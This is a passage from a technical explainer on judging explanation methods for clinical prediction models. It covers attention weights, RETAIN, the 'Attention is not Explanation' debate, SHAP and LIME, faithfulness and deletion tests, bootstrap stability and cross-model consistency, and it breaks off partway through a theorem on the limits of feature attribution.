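A neural network calculates its attention weights as part of every prediction, so mapping them takes almost no extra work. The map usually shades the visits or words with the largest weights, and readers tend to take the darkest as the reasons for the prediction. Some researchers encourage this interpretation. Huang, Yang and Xu (2019) write in *Time-Guided High-Order Attention Model of Longitudinal Heterogeneous Healthcare Data* that their attention weights can help "explain the reasoning process" of a healthcare model.

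### Attention as a weighted sum

Suppose a network has turned each of a patient's visits into a list of numbers, called a vector. A small part of the network, trained along with the rest, gives each visit a score. The softmax function turns the scores into weights, and the network uses these to combine the visits:

αⱼ = exp(eⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eₖ)

c = Σⱼ αⱼhⱼ

Here eⱼ is the score of visit j, αⱼ is its attention weight and hⱼ is its vector. The network calculates the risk from the combined vector c. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In a model of clinical notes, the elements are words instead of visits.

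Attention weights are never negative and add up to 1 within a record, so they only compare elements of that record. If a patient has only one visit, that visit gets a weight of 1, whatever happened during it. In a note of 2,000 words, the average weight is 0.0005. If the software scales a heat map's shading to the largest weight, at least one word will be dark even when nothing in the note is relevant.

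### Why a weight is not a contribution

A visit's effect on the sum depends on both its weight and the value that the weight multiplies. Suppose each visit's vector is a single number and the sum is added directly to the log-odds. If two visits have weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and values of 0.1 and 5, they contribute 0.09 and 0.5. The map would highlight the first visit, although the second contributes more than five times as much. If the second value were −5, that visit would lower the log-odds by 0.5, but the map would look the same.

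A visit's contribution also doesn't show what the model would predict without that visit. In this example the contributions sum to 0.59. Without the visit whose value is 5, the other visit would get all the weight and the sum would fall to 0.1. Without the visit whose value is 0.1, the sum would rise to 5. That visit contributes only +0.09, yet removing it raises the log-odds by 4.41, because its main effect is to take weight away from the other visit. The analyst has to run the model again to find this out.

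### RETAIN's two levels of attention

Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) designed *RETAIN*, a network that avoids part of this problem. It predicts heart failure from the diagnosis, medication and procedure codes in 18 months of a patient's visits. The team used records of 3,884 patients with heart failure and 28,903 without. RETAIN had an AUROC of 0.871, the same as a recurrent network without attention, while logistic regression on counts of the codes reached 0.790.

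RETAIN has a learned vector for every code and represents each visit as the sum of the vectors for its recorded codes. Two recurrent networks then process the visits from latest to earliest. One gives each visit a single softmax weight, α. The other gives each visit a list of weights, β, with one between −1 and 1 for every number in the visit's vector. RETAIN multiplies each visit's vector by both α and β, adds up the results and calculates the log-odds from the sum with a linear equation.

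Once the weights are known, the remaining steps up to the log-odds are all linear. The log-odds therefore equals a constant plus one contribution for each code at each visit:

contribution of code k at visit j = αⱼ × [w · (βⱼ ⊙ mₖ)] × xⱼₖ

Here mₖ is the code's learned vector, and xⱼₖ is 1 if the visit includes the code and 0 if not. The operator ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number, and w · multiplies the result by the final equation's coefficients and adds up the products.

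Suppose a visit has α = 0.6 and β = (0.5, −0.5), and both coefficients in w are 1. A code with the vector (2, 1) contributes 0.6 × (1.0 − 0.5) = +0.30. A code with the vector (1, 3) contributes 0.6 × (0.5 − 1.5) = −0.60. The two codes share the same attention weights, but one raises the predicted risk and the other lowers it. A visit with a large α can also contribute little if its codes cancel out, so α alone does not always show which visit was influential, contrary to what Choi and colleagues write. They do acknowledge that it does not show why a visit was influential.

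Choi and colleagues illustrate the formula with a patient who had skin problems for some time, then an irregular heartbeat, valve disease and coronary disease. The skin codes contributed little, and the predicted risk was 24.7%. With the visits in reverse order, it was 9.0%. Adding two heart medications to the original record lowered the predicted risk from 24.7% to 21.7%. The medications had negative contributions, but the contributions of valve disease and irregular heartbeat at the last visit also shrank, because the new codes changed the attention weights. The formula holds those weights fixed, so it does not give the full effect of adding or deleting a code. Choi and colleagues also suggest that the lower risk shows the benefit of proper medication, but a model's output cannot establish that.

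Jin and colleagues count RETAIN among the methods that give good explanations without losing accuracy. This is mainly because of its contribution formula, which has no equivalent in many networks with attention. In Huang and colleagues' model, the weighted diagnoses and laboratory results pass through another recurrent network and a nonlinear layer, so the output does not divide neatly into a contribution from each input.

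### What changes in transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use attention many times over. For every word or event, a transformer calculates three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. To update one element, it compares that element's query with the keys of the elements it can draw on:

weight of element i = softmax(q · kᵢ / √d)

Here q is the query, kᵢ is the key of element i, and d is the number of entries in each vector. The weighted sum of the values then updates the element. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads, and passes the results to the next layer.

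A transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads has 144 sets of attention weights for a single note. If the note has 500 words, each set contains up to 250,000 weights. Anyone who uses these weights to shade the words of the note has to pick a layer and a head or average over several, and the shading can change with that choice.

The elements are also no longer separate after the first layer, because each vector then includes information from other words. If a note says "no fever", a large weight on "fever" in the last layer may pass on information that came from "no". Each layer also adds its result to the vector it received, so information can reach the prediction without going through that layer's attention. Recurrent networks mix words too. In a network that reads a note in both directions, the vector for each word can depend on the whole note.

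Researchers have proposed corrections for raw transformer weights. *Order in the Court* (2021) mentions one that accounts for the size of the vectors being weighted, which addresses the problem in the two-visit example. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) concludes that pure importance scores are still hard to extract from transformer attention because the heads encode much more than importance.

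### Tests on clinical notes

Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, tested attention on five tasks. Three used notes from MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the Boston intensive care database, to predict readmission within 30 days, death within a year, and which of 25 conditions a patient had. The other two used notes from 7,174 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital to predict readmission for complications after hip or knee surgery. The notes averaged about 2,600 to 3,900 words per patient.

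The main model was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, that read the notes in both directions. Attention clearly improved its AUROC, but only to about the level of a logistic regression on the words in the notes:

| Prediction | LSTM without attention | LSTM with attention | Same LSTM with substituted weights | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
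| Death within a year | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Knee complications | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Hip complications | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 25 conditions | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

To test the weights as explanations, the team compared them with gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a word's input changes slightly. They used Kendall's tau, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the LSTM, the average tau was between 0.24 and 0.49, so attention and gradients agreed on the order of about 62% to 75% of word pairs, compared with 50% by chance. For a simpler network that processes each word separately, tau was between 0.55 and 0.89. This fits the problem of mixed words, since each weight in the simpler network applies to a single word.

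Jain and colleagues next shuffled each patient's attention weights among the words 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged. In a large majority of cases, the predictions barely changed. For one patient, very different weights changed the output only from 0.694 to 0.699. They conclude that nobody should say the model made a prediction because of the words with large weights.

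One possible reason is that the LSTM's vectors resemble each other. If every word's vector has the value 2, any weights that add up to 1 give a weighted average of 2. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work that found such similarity in LSTMs. This similarity would not explain the same result in the simpler network, but in a long note, many different sets of weights can also give nearly the same average.

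In the last test, the team replaced the LSTM's attention weights with weights made by applying the softmax function to the absolute values of the logistic regression's word coefficients. AUROC changed little for three of the five predictions (fourth column of the table), although the substituted weights could differ considerably from the learned ones. AUROC fell more for death and for the 25 conditions. For the conditions, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is more sensitive to false alarms, also fell from 0.58 to 0.48. The learned weights therefore mattered for some predictions. Predictions for individual patients can also change while AUROC stays similar, and the knee test set had only 48 complications.

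### A test on patients with stroke

Feng, Hanna and colleagues (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Can Attention Be Used to Explain EHR-Based Mortality Prediction Tasks*. They built a transformer to predict death between the second and seventh day in intensive care after a haemorrhagic stroke (bleeding in the brain). The model used hourly readings of seven vital signs from the first 24 hours, plus 196 other features. The data covered 2,089 stays, of which 14% ended in death, but the team dropped most of the survivors to leave 614 stays, half of which ended in death. The transformer's AUROC was 0.849, compared with 0.822 for logistic regression.

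To test the explanations, they replaced the highest-ranked features with random values and measured the fall in AUROC, which should be large. They then did the same with the lowest-ranked features, where the fall should be small. For the transformer, the results were:

| Measure | Ranking by attention | Ranking by SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in AUROC, top features replaced | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Fall in predicted probability, top features replaced | 0.25 | 0.29 |
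| Fall in AUROC, bottom features replaced | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Fall in predicted probability, bottom features replaced | 0.00 | 0.07 |

Feng and colleagues write that attention surpassed SHAP, but they compare attention in the transformer with SHAP in the logistic regression and an LSTM, which does not separate the quality of the explanations from differences between the models. Within the transformer, SHAP was better at finding important features, and attention was better at finding unimportant ones. Attention did identify important inputs, since replacing them cut the AUROC to about 0.49, no better than guessing. But this is a single small data set, and without a random ranking for comparison, we can't tell how far the AUROC would have fallen anyway.

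### The dispute over "Attention is not Explanation"

The tests on clinical notes follow a broader study, *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), which began a long dispute. Jain and Wallace argued that if attention weights explain predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce different predictions. They found that neither held consistently for LSTMs.

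Their data included discharge summaries labelled for diabetes and for the type of anaemia. Attention agreed only moderately with gradients, with an average tau of 0.38 to 0.47, and no better with a measure that deletes each word in turn and records the change in the output. Gradients and the deletion measure agreed with each other more than attention agreed with either. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accept this part as convincing in the best-known reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*. But most words in a 2,000-word summary hardly affect the output, so their ranking is close to arbitrary, which lowers tau even if the measures agree on the few words that matter.

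The premise about different weights is more contested. In one negative film review, the model's largest weight was on "waste". Jain and Wallace found other weights that highlighted "was" and gave the same prediction. They argue that the two words cannot both be responsible, so neither set of weights can be relied on.

Wiegreffe and Pinter object that the attention weights cannot be treated separately from the rest of the model. The network learned to calculate them along with everything else, but Jain and Wallace changed them separately for each text without showing that any trained network would produce the new weights. An average film review has 179 words and the weights have to reproduce only one number, the prediction, so it is not surprising that other weights can do so. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention offers one possible explanation, so finding another does not refute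 it.

They then trained the LSTM with equal weights for all words. Its F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 for anaemia. The score hardly changed for two sets of news articles, so attention weights could explain little about those predictions. They also retrained the same model from eight random starting points. The weights varied a great deal between runs for summaries without diabetes, which makes the different weights that Jain and Wallace found less striking. This variation also makes a single model's attention map a less reliable way to learn about a disease.

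Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained complete networks to give similar predictions with different attention weights. They then tested whether the weights were useful to a simpler model that sees each word without its context. For diabetes, the simpler model scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.753 with the original LSTM's weights and 0.503 with the alternative ones. For anaemia, the alternative weights did as well as the originals, 0.932 against 0.931. The original diabetes weights clearly mark informative words, but the LSTM may not have relied on those words, so this test does not establish faithfulness.

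In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Serrano and Smith set selected attention weights to zero and rescaled the rest. According to Liu and colleagues, they concluded that large weights do not necessarily mark the inputs that matter most to a prediction. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites later work arguing that whether attention is interpretable depends heavily on the language task.

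Wiegreffe and Pinter are right that an attention map is not proved false just because different weights can give the same prediction. But a hospital that shows doctors an attention map needs positive evidence that the highlighted words affect the prediction, which their tests don't provide.

### Whether highlighted inputs support the prediction

Liu and colleagues tested whether the input with the largest weight supports the model's prediction. Their faithfulness violation test removes that input and checks the model's confidence in its original answer. If the confidence rises, the input had been lowering it, and the test counts a violation.

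They applied the test to nine explanation methods on language and image tasks. Raw attention was among the worst, with violations in 31% of cases for Yelp reviews, 28% for news articles and 40% for questions about images. Multiplying each weight by its gradient, which measures how the output changes as the weight changes, cut these rates to 2%, 3% and 6%. Most methods also had more violations in networks with more layers.

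In the two-visit example, the gradient of the output with respect to each weight is that visit's value. Multiplying each weight by its gradient gives 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.1 × −5 = −0.5, which are the visits' actual contributions, including their signs. In a deeper network, the product only approximates the contribution.

A doctor who sees "anticoagulant" highlighted beside a high predicted risk will probably assume that it raised the risk, even if attention is meant to show only the size of a word's influence and not its direction. The models in this test were LSTMs, convolutional networks and early transformers, none of them clinical, so the percentages may not apply to current health-record models.

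### Tests on recent models

In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) directly tested attention against integrated gradients in newer health-record networks. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a reference input to the patient's own and multiplies it by the difference between the two. The networks predicted death, readmission and long stays from the first 48 hours of 28,626 intensive care stays in MIMIC-III and 46,140 in MIMIC-IV. The researchers replaced the measurements each method ranked highest with the same patient's nearest value in time and recorded how much the prediction changed, with a larger change meaning a more faithful ranking.

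| Network | Attention | Integrated gradients | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with values sorted into bins | 0.053 | 0.060 | 0.002 |
| Same transformer, pretrained | 0.019 | 0.051 | 0.003 |
| HyMaTE | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.002 |
| STraTS | 0.016 | 0.067 | 0.007 |

Attention beat the random ranking on all four networks. It scored close to integrated gradients on two of them, but far lower on the pretrained transformer and STraTS. Pretraining alone cut its score by almost two thirds, so a good result for one version of a network may not hold for another. In a separate test, the team applied a mortality model trained on MIMIC-III to later MIMIC-IV patients. Attention's score barely changed (0.100 and 0.097), while the score for integrated gradients fell from 0.086 to 0.045.

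The maps were not very plausible either. Yeo and colleagues checked whether attention picked out measurements that count as severe under SOFA, an intensive care severity score. The AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.57, only a little better than chance.

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* that attention "when leveraged properly" is efficient and faithful. They tested a method that combines attention maps with their gradients, using two attention networks and three prediction tasks from MIMIC-IV. It did better than integrated gradients in four of the six combinations and better than KernelSHAP and LIME in five. It was also about 15 times faster than integrated gradients. Four out of six is weak evidence, because a method only as good as integrated gradients would win at least four comparisons about a third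 of the time. The team did not test raw attention, so their conclusion does not support using an ordinary attention map.

*CVTA* (2026), which presents a network for irregular time series, concludes that the network's raw attention weights are faithful, because setting the weights of the three most attended variables to zero made its predictions substantially less accurate. The LSTMs' predictions, by contrast, barely changed when researchers shuffled the weights. But removing the largest terms from a sum usually changes it, so zeroing the weights shows that those variables matter without showing that attention ranks them correctly.

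The evidence on language models is less encouraging. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, tested last-layer attention in versions of Llama and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Removing the words that attention ranked highly had about the same effect as using random scores (0.768 against 0.779 on one model and 0.507 against 0.499 on the other). When they kept those words and removed others, attention did better than random. The texts were film reviews, questions and biographies, so models that read clinical notes may behave differently. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026) examines a language model that detects dementia from transcripts, using integrated gradients, several training runs and deletion tests instead of relying on attention. It warns that such models may pick up on transcription tags or the interviewer's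 words.

Raw attention weights often carry some information about what a health-record model uses, but researchers cannot tell how faithful the weights are without testing that model.

### What to conclude from a map and what to compute beside it

An attention map shows which elements had the largest weights in the layers and heads the analyst chose to display. An accurate caption would be "The word 'intubated' received 12% of the weight in the last layer, averaged over all heads." It would be wrong to write that "intubated" accounted for 12% of the risk, or that the risk was high because of it.

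The attention map can still be useful for deciding what to investigate. A large weight on a template heading, a mistyped value or a phrase that reveals the outcome is a good reason to remove that element and run the model again. A sensible-looking map is a much weaker reason to trust the model, because the model may also rely on words with small weights.

For a network like RETAIN, the analyst should publish the contributions calculated from its formula instead of the visit weights. For other networks, attention combined with its gradients is quick to compute and, if the software keeps the signs, shows whether each input raised or lowered the prediction. Integrated gradients also works without attention, but it depends on a reference input, much as SHAP depends on background data. *Order in the Court* cites Bastings and Filippova, who reasonably ask why researchers worry about the faithfulness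 of attention when methods designed to measure importance already exist.

Whichever ranking the analyst uses, the next step is to remove or replace the top elements, rerun the whole network and compare the change in the prediction with the change from doing the same to an equal number of random elements. The network should recalculate its attention weights during this test, because redistributing them can matter a lot, as the two-visit example shows. Training a version with equal attention weights shows whether the model needs attention, and retraining from several random starting points shows whether the attention map is stable. For clinical notes, the analyst should also fit a logistic regression to the words. In Jain and colleagues' study, it predicted about as well as the LSTM with attention, and its coefficients show the size and direction of each word's effect on the prediction.

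## Testing whether an explanation is faithful and stable

Faithfulness and stability need separate tests. An explanation is stable if it changes little when the analyst reruns the method, resamples the data or shifts the patient's values slightly. It makes sense to start with the checks that take seconds, because an explanation that fails one needs fixing before the slower tests are informative.

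### The sum check

For SHAP, the quickest check is whether the baseline and the SHAP values add up to the prediction. Passing it is little evidence that the individual values are correct, because an equal split of 0.20 per feature would also pass for the patient in the three-factor example.

KernelSHAP always passes the additivity check, so the check cannot detect noise from using too few coalitions. The analyst can check for that noise by doubling the number of coalitions and seeing whether the SHAP values change. For LIME, the first check is the local fit.

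### Deleting and inserting features

A deletion test replaces one of the patient's values with a reference value, reruns the model and records the change in risk. In the three-factor example, the result depends on the reference. The table compares a reference patient who has none of the factors with a background in which half the patients have high lactate only and half have no factor:

| Feature reset | Fall in risk, empty reference | SHAP value, empty reference | Fall in risk, half-and-half background | SHAP value, half-and-half background |
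|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.175 |
| Blood pressure | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.225 |
| Age | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The deletion test and SHAP both put lactate first with the empty reference and blood pressure first with the half-and-half background. A team that uses the same background for its SHAP values and its deletion test will therefore tend to confirm its own choice, while one that uses different backgrounds may reject a correct calculation. The test can show whether a ranking fits the model for a given reference, but not whether that reference suits the clinical question.

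A fuller version resets the features one after another, starting with the highest-ranked, and leaves each one reset. A good ranking should make the prediction fall early. One way to score this is

deletion score = 1 − (1/d) Σ (f₀ − fₖ) / (f₀ − f_d)

where d is the number of features, f₀ is the original prediction and fₖ is the prediction after resetting the top k features. Σ adds up the results for k from 1 to d, and a lower score is better. An insertion test starts from the reference patient and adds the patient's values in the same order. Its score is the average share of the total rise reached at each step, so a higher score is better. With the empty reference, three of the six possible orders give:

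| Order | Risk after each deletion | Deletion score | Risk after each insertion | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate, blood pressure, age (SHAP's order) | 0.20, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.30, 0.60, 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Lactate, age, blood pressure | 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.30, 0.40, 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Blood pressure, lactate, age | 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.10, 0.60, 0.70 | 0.61 |

Of the six possible orders, SHAP's has the best insertion score but only the second-best deletion score. Once lactate is reset to normal, blood pressure no longer affects the predicted risk, so resetting age next gives a better deletion score. The SHAP values are exact, so the second-best score does not indicate an error in them. A random order would average 0.22 for deletion and 0.56 for insertion. Analysts should always report the comparison with a random order, because resetting enough features changes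 almost any prediction.

Deletion can also miss features when either one alone is enough to produce the effect. Suppose a model adds 40 percentage points to its prediction if either creatinine or the eGFR calculated from it is abnormal. If a patient has both abnormalities, resetting only one to normal doesn't change the prediction, while SHAP gives each feature 20 points against a reference patient with normal results. Resetting both together lowers the prediction by the full 40 points.

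### An audit of eight SHAP variants

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compared eight ways of filling in missing features when computing SHAP values for logistic regression and LightGBM models. They used five data sets, one about maternal health and the others about credit, income and fraud. Their deletion score uses entropy, a measure of a prediction's uncertainty that peaks at a risk of 50%, instead of the risk itself. This score can fail for clinical models because risks of 90% and 10% have the same entropy, so the formula divides by zero if deleting features moves a patient's predicted risk from one to the other.

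None of the eight variants did best on every measure. Setting missing features to zero gave the best average deletion score, 0.11, compared with 0.15 to 0.20 for the rest. The best insertion score, 0.95, came from a variant that compares each case only with background cases whose model outputs fall in a chosen range. This variant was also the most sensitive to small changes in the case.

The team then asked 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, to review cases with one of the variants or with no explanation, and collected 3,735 reviews. The two variants with the best deletion and insertion scores were among the three that participants found most confusing, with odds of being rated clear 43% and 32% below average. None of the test scores predicted greater clarity or confidence. No variant reliably made decisions more accurate, although several made participants more confident.

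These results don't justify dropping deletion tests, because a faithful description of a model can be hard to read. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues recommend using such scores to debug explanations and testing separately whether people find the explanations useful. None of the reviews came from a clinical setting, so the effects on clarity and confidence may differ there.

### Models and data with known answers

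Analysts can also test the software on a model whose workings they already know. Suppose a logistic regression adds 0.5 to the log-odds for each unit of lactate, the background average is 2 and the patient's lactate is 4. Interventional SHAP should give lactate a value of +1.0. Any other value points to a mistake in the set-up, such as columns in the wrong order or the wrong background data.

An analyst can test curved effects in the same way with an additive model, which is a sum of separate curves, one per feature. For such a model, interventional SHAP gives each feature the height of its curve at the patient's value minus the curve's average height, as Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) note in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* The analyst can also enter the three-factor formula and check that the software returns 0.35, 0.10 and 0.15. Passing these tests shows that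 the software works as intended, but not that splitting an interaction equally is a helpful way to describe a black-box model.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compared the SHAP software's values with exact Shapley values on logical circuits, for which the exact values could be calculated. The software's values essentially never matched the exact ones, and they almost never ranked the features in the same order. But the exact values treat every combination of inputs as equally likely, so a mismatch is evidence against the software only if its background data follow the same distribution.

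With synthetic data, the analyst also invents the patients' outcomes. For example, the analyst could take the features of 10,000 real patients, calculate each patient's risk of death from the three-factor formula, and randomly assign deaths according to those risks. Using real features preserves the correlations between them. The analyst then adds a bed number that has no effect on the outcome, trains the black-box model and computes the explanation.

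A large SHAP value for the bed number may be right, because the model could have learned a false pattern from chance differences between beds. Changing only the bed number and rerunning the model shows whether it did. If the prediction changes, the explanation has revealed a fault in the model. An evaluator who compared the explanation only with the formula that generated the simulated deaths would wrongly conclude that the explanation was at fault.

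The analyst can also plant a shortcut in the training data, such as a ward code that closely tracks death, confirm that the model relies on it, and then check whether the explanation reveals it. A method that reveals this shortcut may still miss a subtler one, such as a combination of ward and time of day.

### Refitting the model on resampled patients

Yang and Liu recommend reporting bootstrap confidence intervals with SHAP values, especially when the outcome is rare. To make a bootstrap sample, the analyst draws patients from the training data with replacement until the sample is as large as the original. Some patients appear several times, and about 37% do not appear. The analyst then repeats the analysis on this sample, including filling in missing values, selecting features and tuning, because each step can change the ranking of features.

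Every refitted model should be explained with the same test patients and the same background data, so that the intervals reflect changes in the model alone. After several hundred refits, the middle 95% of the results gives an interval for each feature's average SHAP size and for its rank. An invented example with five features might look like this, in log-odds:

| Feature | Average size (95% interval) | Rank (95% interval) | Refits with the feature in the top three |
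|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 0.45 (0.38–0.52) | 1 (1–1) | 100% |
| Age | 0.30 (0.22–0.38) | 2 (2–4) | 76% |
| Urea | 0.28 (0.20–0.36) | 3 (2–4) | 66% |
| Systolic pressure | 0.27 (0.18–0.36) | 4 (2–4) | 58% |
| Potassium | 0.08 (0.04–0.13) | 5 (5–5) | 0% |

An accurate summary would be "Lactate ranked first and potassium last in almost every refit, but the order of age, urea and systolic pressure is uncertain." Calling age the second most important predictor would be misleading, because it fell out of the top three in 24% of refits.

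These intervals never include zero, even for a useless feature, because the average is taken over absolute SHAP values and so cannot be negative. To see how large a useless feature's average can get, the analyst can add a column of random numbers before refitting. There is little reason to discuss a real feature that does not clearly outrank this column.

Some analysts keep the model fixed and resample only the patients they explain, which gives much narrower intervals. If the absolute SHAP values for age have a standard deviation of 0.3 across 900 test patients, the interval for their mean is only about ±0.02, compared with ±0.08 in the table. The narrow interval is correct for describing this one model, but the wide one is correct for claims about which features predict death. Gosiewska and Biecek also use the word "bootstrapping" for their error bars, but those bars come from 100 random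 orders of the features, with the model and the patient fixed. They show how strongly the features interact, not how much the explanation would change with other patients.

The same refits give an interval for each bar in one patient's chart. The analyst should report the range of predicted risks beside the chart. If a patient's predicted risk varies from 15% to 45% across refits, a detailed breakdown of the original 28% explains a number that is mostly due to chance in sampling.

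A related check keeps the model fixed and compares the patient's explanation with those of similar patients. In the heart disease model that Günther and colleagues used to illustrate their explanation cards, age had a SHAP value of −0.22 for one 43-year-old, and most patients of about that age had values between −0.3 and −0.1. In another example, the values were positive for some of a patient's 50 nearest neighbours and negative for others, even among people of nearly the same age. A doctor who saw only that patient's value could not tell whether similar people had similar values.

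An unstable explanation is not always a wrong one. If a model's risk jumps when lactate passes 4.0, a faithful explanation has to change there too. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues allow for this by dividing the change in the SHAP values by the change in the prediction:

sensitivity = ‖φ(x + ε) − φ(x)‖ / ( |f(x + ε) − f(x)| + δ )

Here ε is a small change to the patient's data x, φ is the list of SHAP values, the double bars denote the overall size of the change, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A high result means the SHAP values changed a lot while the prediction hardly changed.

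Even perfect stability says nothing about faithfulness. A program that always ranked features alphabetically would give the same answer in every refit.

### Comparing SHAP with LIME

Many teams run a second explanation method and treat agreement between the two as confirmation. However, Günther and colleagues cite researchers, including Krishna and colleagues (2024), who found that different methods tend to give widely different results.

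Gosiewska and Biecek compare LIME and SHAP on a random forest trained on Titanic passenger data. For a two-year-old boy in second class, LIME gave −0.16 for age, +0.41 for sex and −0.03 for ticket class, while SHAP gave +0.41 for age, −0.09 for sex and +0.24 for ticket class. They suggest that interactions between the features caused these differences. The effect of ticket class in this model does depend strongly on age.

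Interactions may not fully explain the disagreement, because all three signs are reversed between LIME and SHAP. The signs would also be reversed if the LIME values described the chance of death and the SHAP values the chance of survival. LIME's positive value for being male fits this possibility, since men on the Titanic were much less likely to survive than women. The two methods would still disagree about whether age or sex mattered more. Before looking for a deeper cause, an analyst should check that both methods explain the same outcome on the same scale, and rule out LIME's random variation between runs.

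Agreement between SHAP and LIME is weak evidence of faithfulness because the methods share weaknesses. Both describe the model with a sum of separate feature effects. Interventional SHAP and LIME also run the model on artificial patients whose combinations of feature values may be unrealistic.

SHAP and LIME can both mislead in the same way, as the earlier example of a duplicate feature shows, where X2 equals X1 in every real patient. Interventional SHAP gave X2 a value of −0.10 because the second model makes strange predictions for impossible patients. LIME with its default kernel width gives about −0.24, so both charts would show X2 as protective.

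The three-factor patient is a milder case. Correcting the patient's low blood pressure would lower the predicted risk by 30 points. SHAP's value for low blood pressure is 0.15 and LIME's is 0.172, and a doctor could take this close match as proof that the risk would fall by only about 16 points.

Agreement between SHAP and LIME makes some errors less likely, such as a mislabelled column in one of the programs. It doesn't protect against deliberate concealment, because developers can build models whose SHAP and LIME outputs hide a feature that the models use. Testing the model directly on realistic patients, for example by replacing a group of related values with those of a similar real patient, is a better second check because it doesn't rely on an additive formula.

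### Similar accuracy, different explanations

Models that predict about equally well can have different explanations. In *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, Alalawi (2026) trained five models on data from 615 people, of whom 540 were blood donors or suspected donors, 24 had hepatitis, 21 had fibrosis and 30 had cirrhosis. The 12 features were age, sex and ten blood tests. All five models classified more than 94% of the test patients correctly, but classifying everyone as a donor would have been correct about 88% of the time.

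Alalawi ranked the features in each model by average SHAP size and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation. This is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones:

| Models compared | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Random forest, XGBoost and LightGBM with each other | 0.92–0.96 |
| Logistic regression with the three tree models | 0.62–0.64 |
| Support vector machine with the three tree models | 0.52–0.57 |
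| Logistic regression with support vector machine | 0.70 |

With 12 features, a correlation of 0.52 means that a feature's rank typically differs by about three places between the two models, while a correlation of 0.95 means a difference of about one place. The liver enzyme AST ranked first in all five models, so the rankings differed only for the features below it.

Alalawi held the models' settings fixed and concludes that any differences in the rankings must come from the type of model, but the explanation software also differed. The tree models used TreeSHAP, while the other two used KernelSHAP with 30 summary points as background data. The correlations are low for every pair of models that mixes TreeSHAP with KernelSHAP, and for no other pair. Some of the gap may come from different backgrounds or output scales. Rerunning all five models with KernelSHAP and the same background would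 separate the effect of the model type from that of the explanation software and its settings.

LIME's explanations also conflicted across models for the patient chosen to represent cirrhosis. The liver enzyme GGT counted towards cirrhosis in the random forest, LightGBM and the support vector machine, but against it in XGBoost and logistic regression.

The study also compared the top five features from SHAP and LIME for each model and disease stage, which Alalawi calls a practical heuristic. The two lists shared between one and four features. Two random lists of five from 12 features would share about two on average, and at least three about 31% of the time. The average overlap was 2.5 features for logistic regression, hardly better than chance, and 4.0 for the random forest. These figures are weak evidence of whether the methods agree on a particular patient, because the SHAP lists summarised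 50 people and all four groups, while each LIME list described one person and one group.

The choice of which model to explain was also uncertain. Logistic regression had the best F1 score on the single test set (0.790, averaged over the four groups) but the worst when Alalawi repeated five-fold cross-validation with five random seeds (0.591). The test set contained only four people with fibrosis, five with hepatitis and six with cirrhosis, so the results for one or two patients could determine which model a paper presents. Repeating the model selection in each bootstrap sample would capture this uncertainty.

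Alalawi argues that an explanation is clinically trustworthy only if it still holds when a different model is used. This is a sensible standard for claims about liver disease, but it does not test faithfulness, because faithful explanations of models that work differently should differ. Agreement across models also does not prove a claim about the disease, because all the models may have learned the same bias from the same 615 people.

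### What SHAP values cannot reveal about a complex model

Even exact SHAP values have limits. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether a feature's attribution shows how the prediction would change if that feature changed slightly from the patient's current value.

A feature's SHAP value does not show how the predicted risk would change if the feature changed. Suppose a model's only feature is lactate, and it predicts a risk of 30% for a patient with a lactate of 4. If the average predicted risk in the background data is 20%, lactate's SHAP value must be +0.10. With that average, the value is the same whether the risk rises from 25% at a lactate of 3.5 to 35% at 4.5 or falls from 35% to 25%. Two models can also make identical predictions around a lactate of 4 but have different SHAP values there because their average risks differ.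 If those averages are 20% and 40%, the SHAP values are +0.10 and −0.10.

The theorem extends this to models with many features. It covers any method with two properties. The attributions must add up to the prediction minus the baseline, and in a model without interactions each feature's attribution must depend only on that feature's own part of the model. SHAP and integrated gradients both qualify. For any rule that uses the attribution to choose between two possible behaviours, such as rising and falling,

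specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

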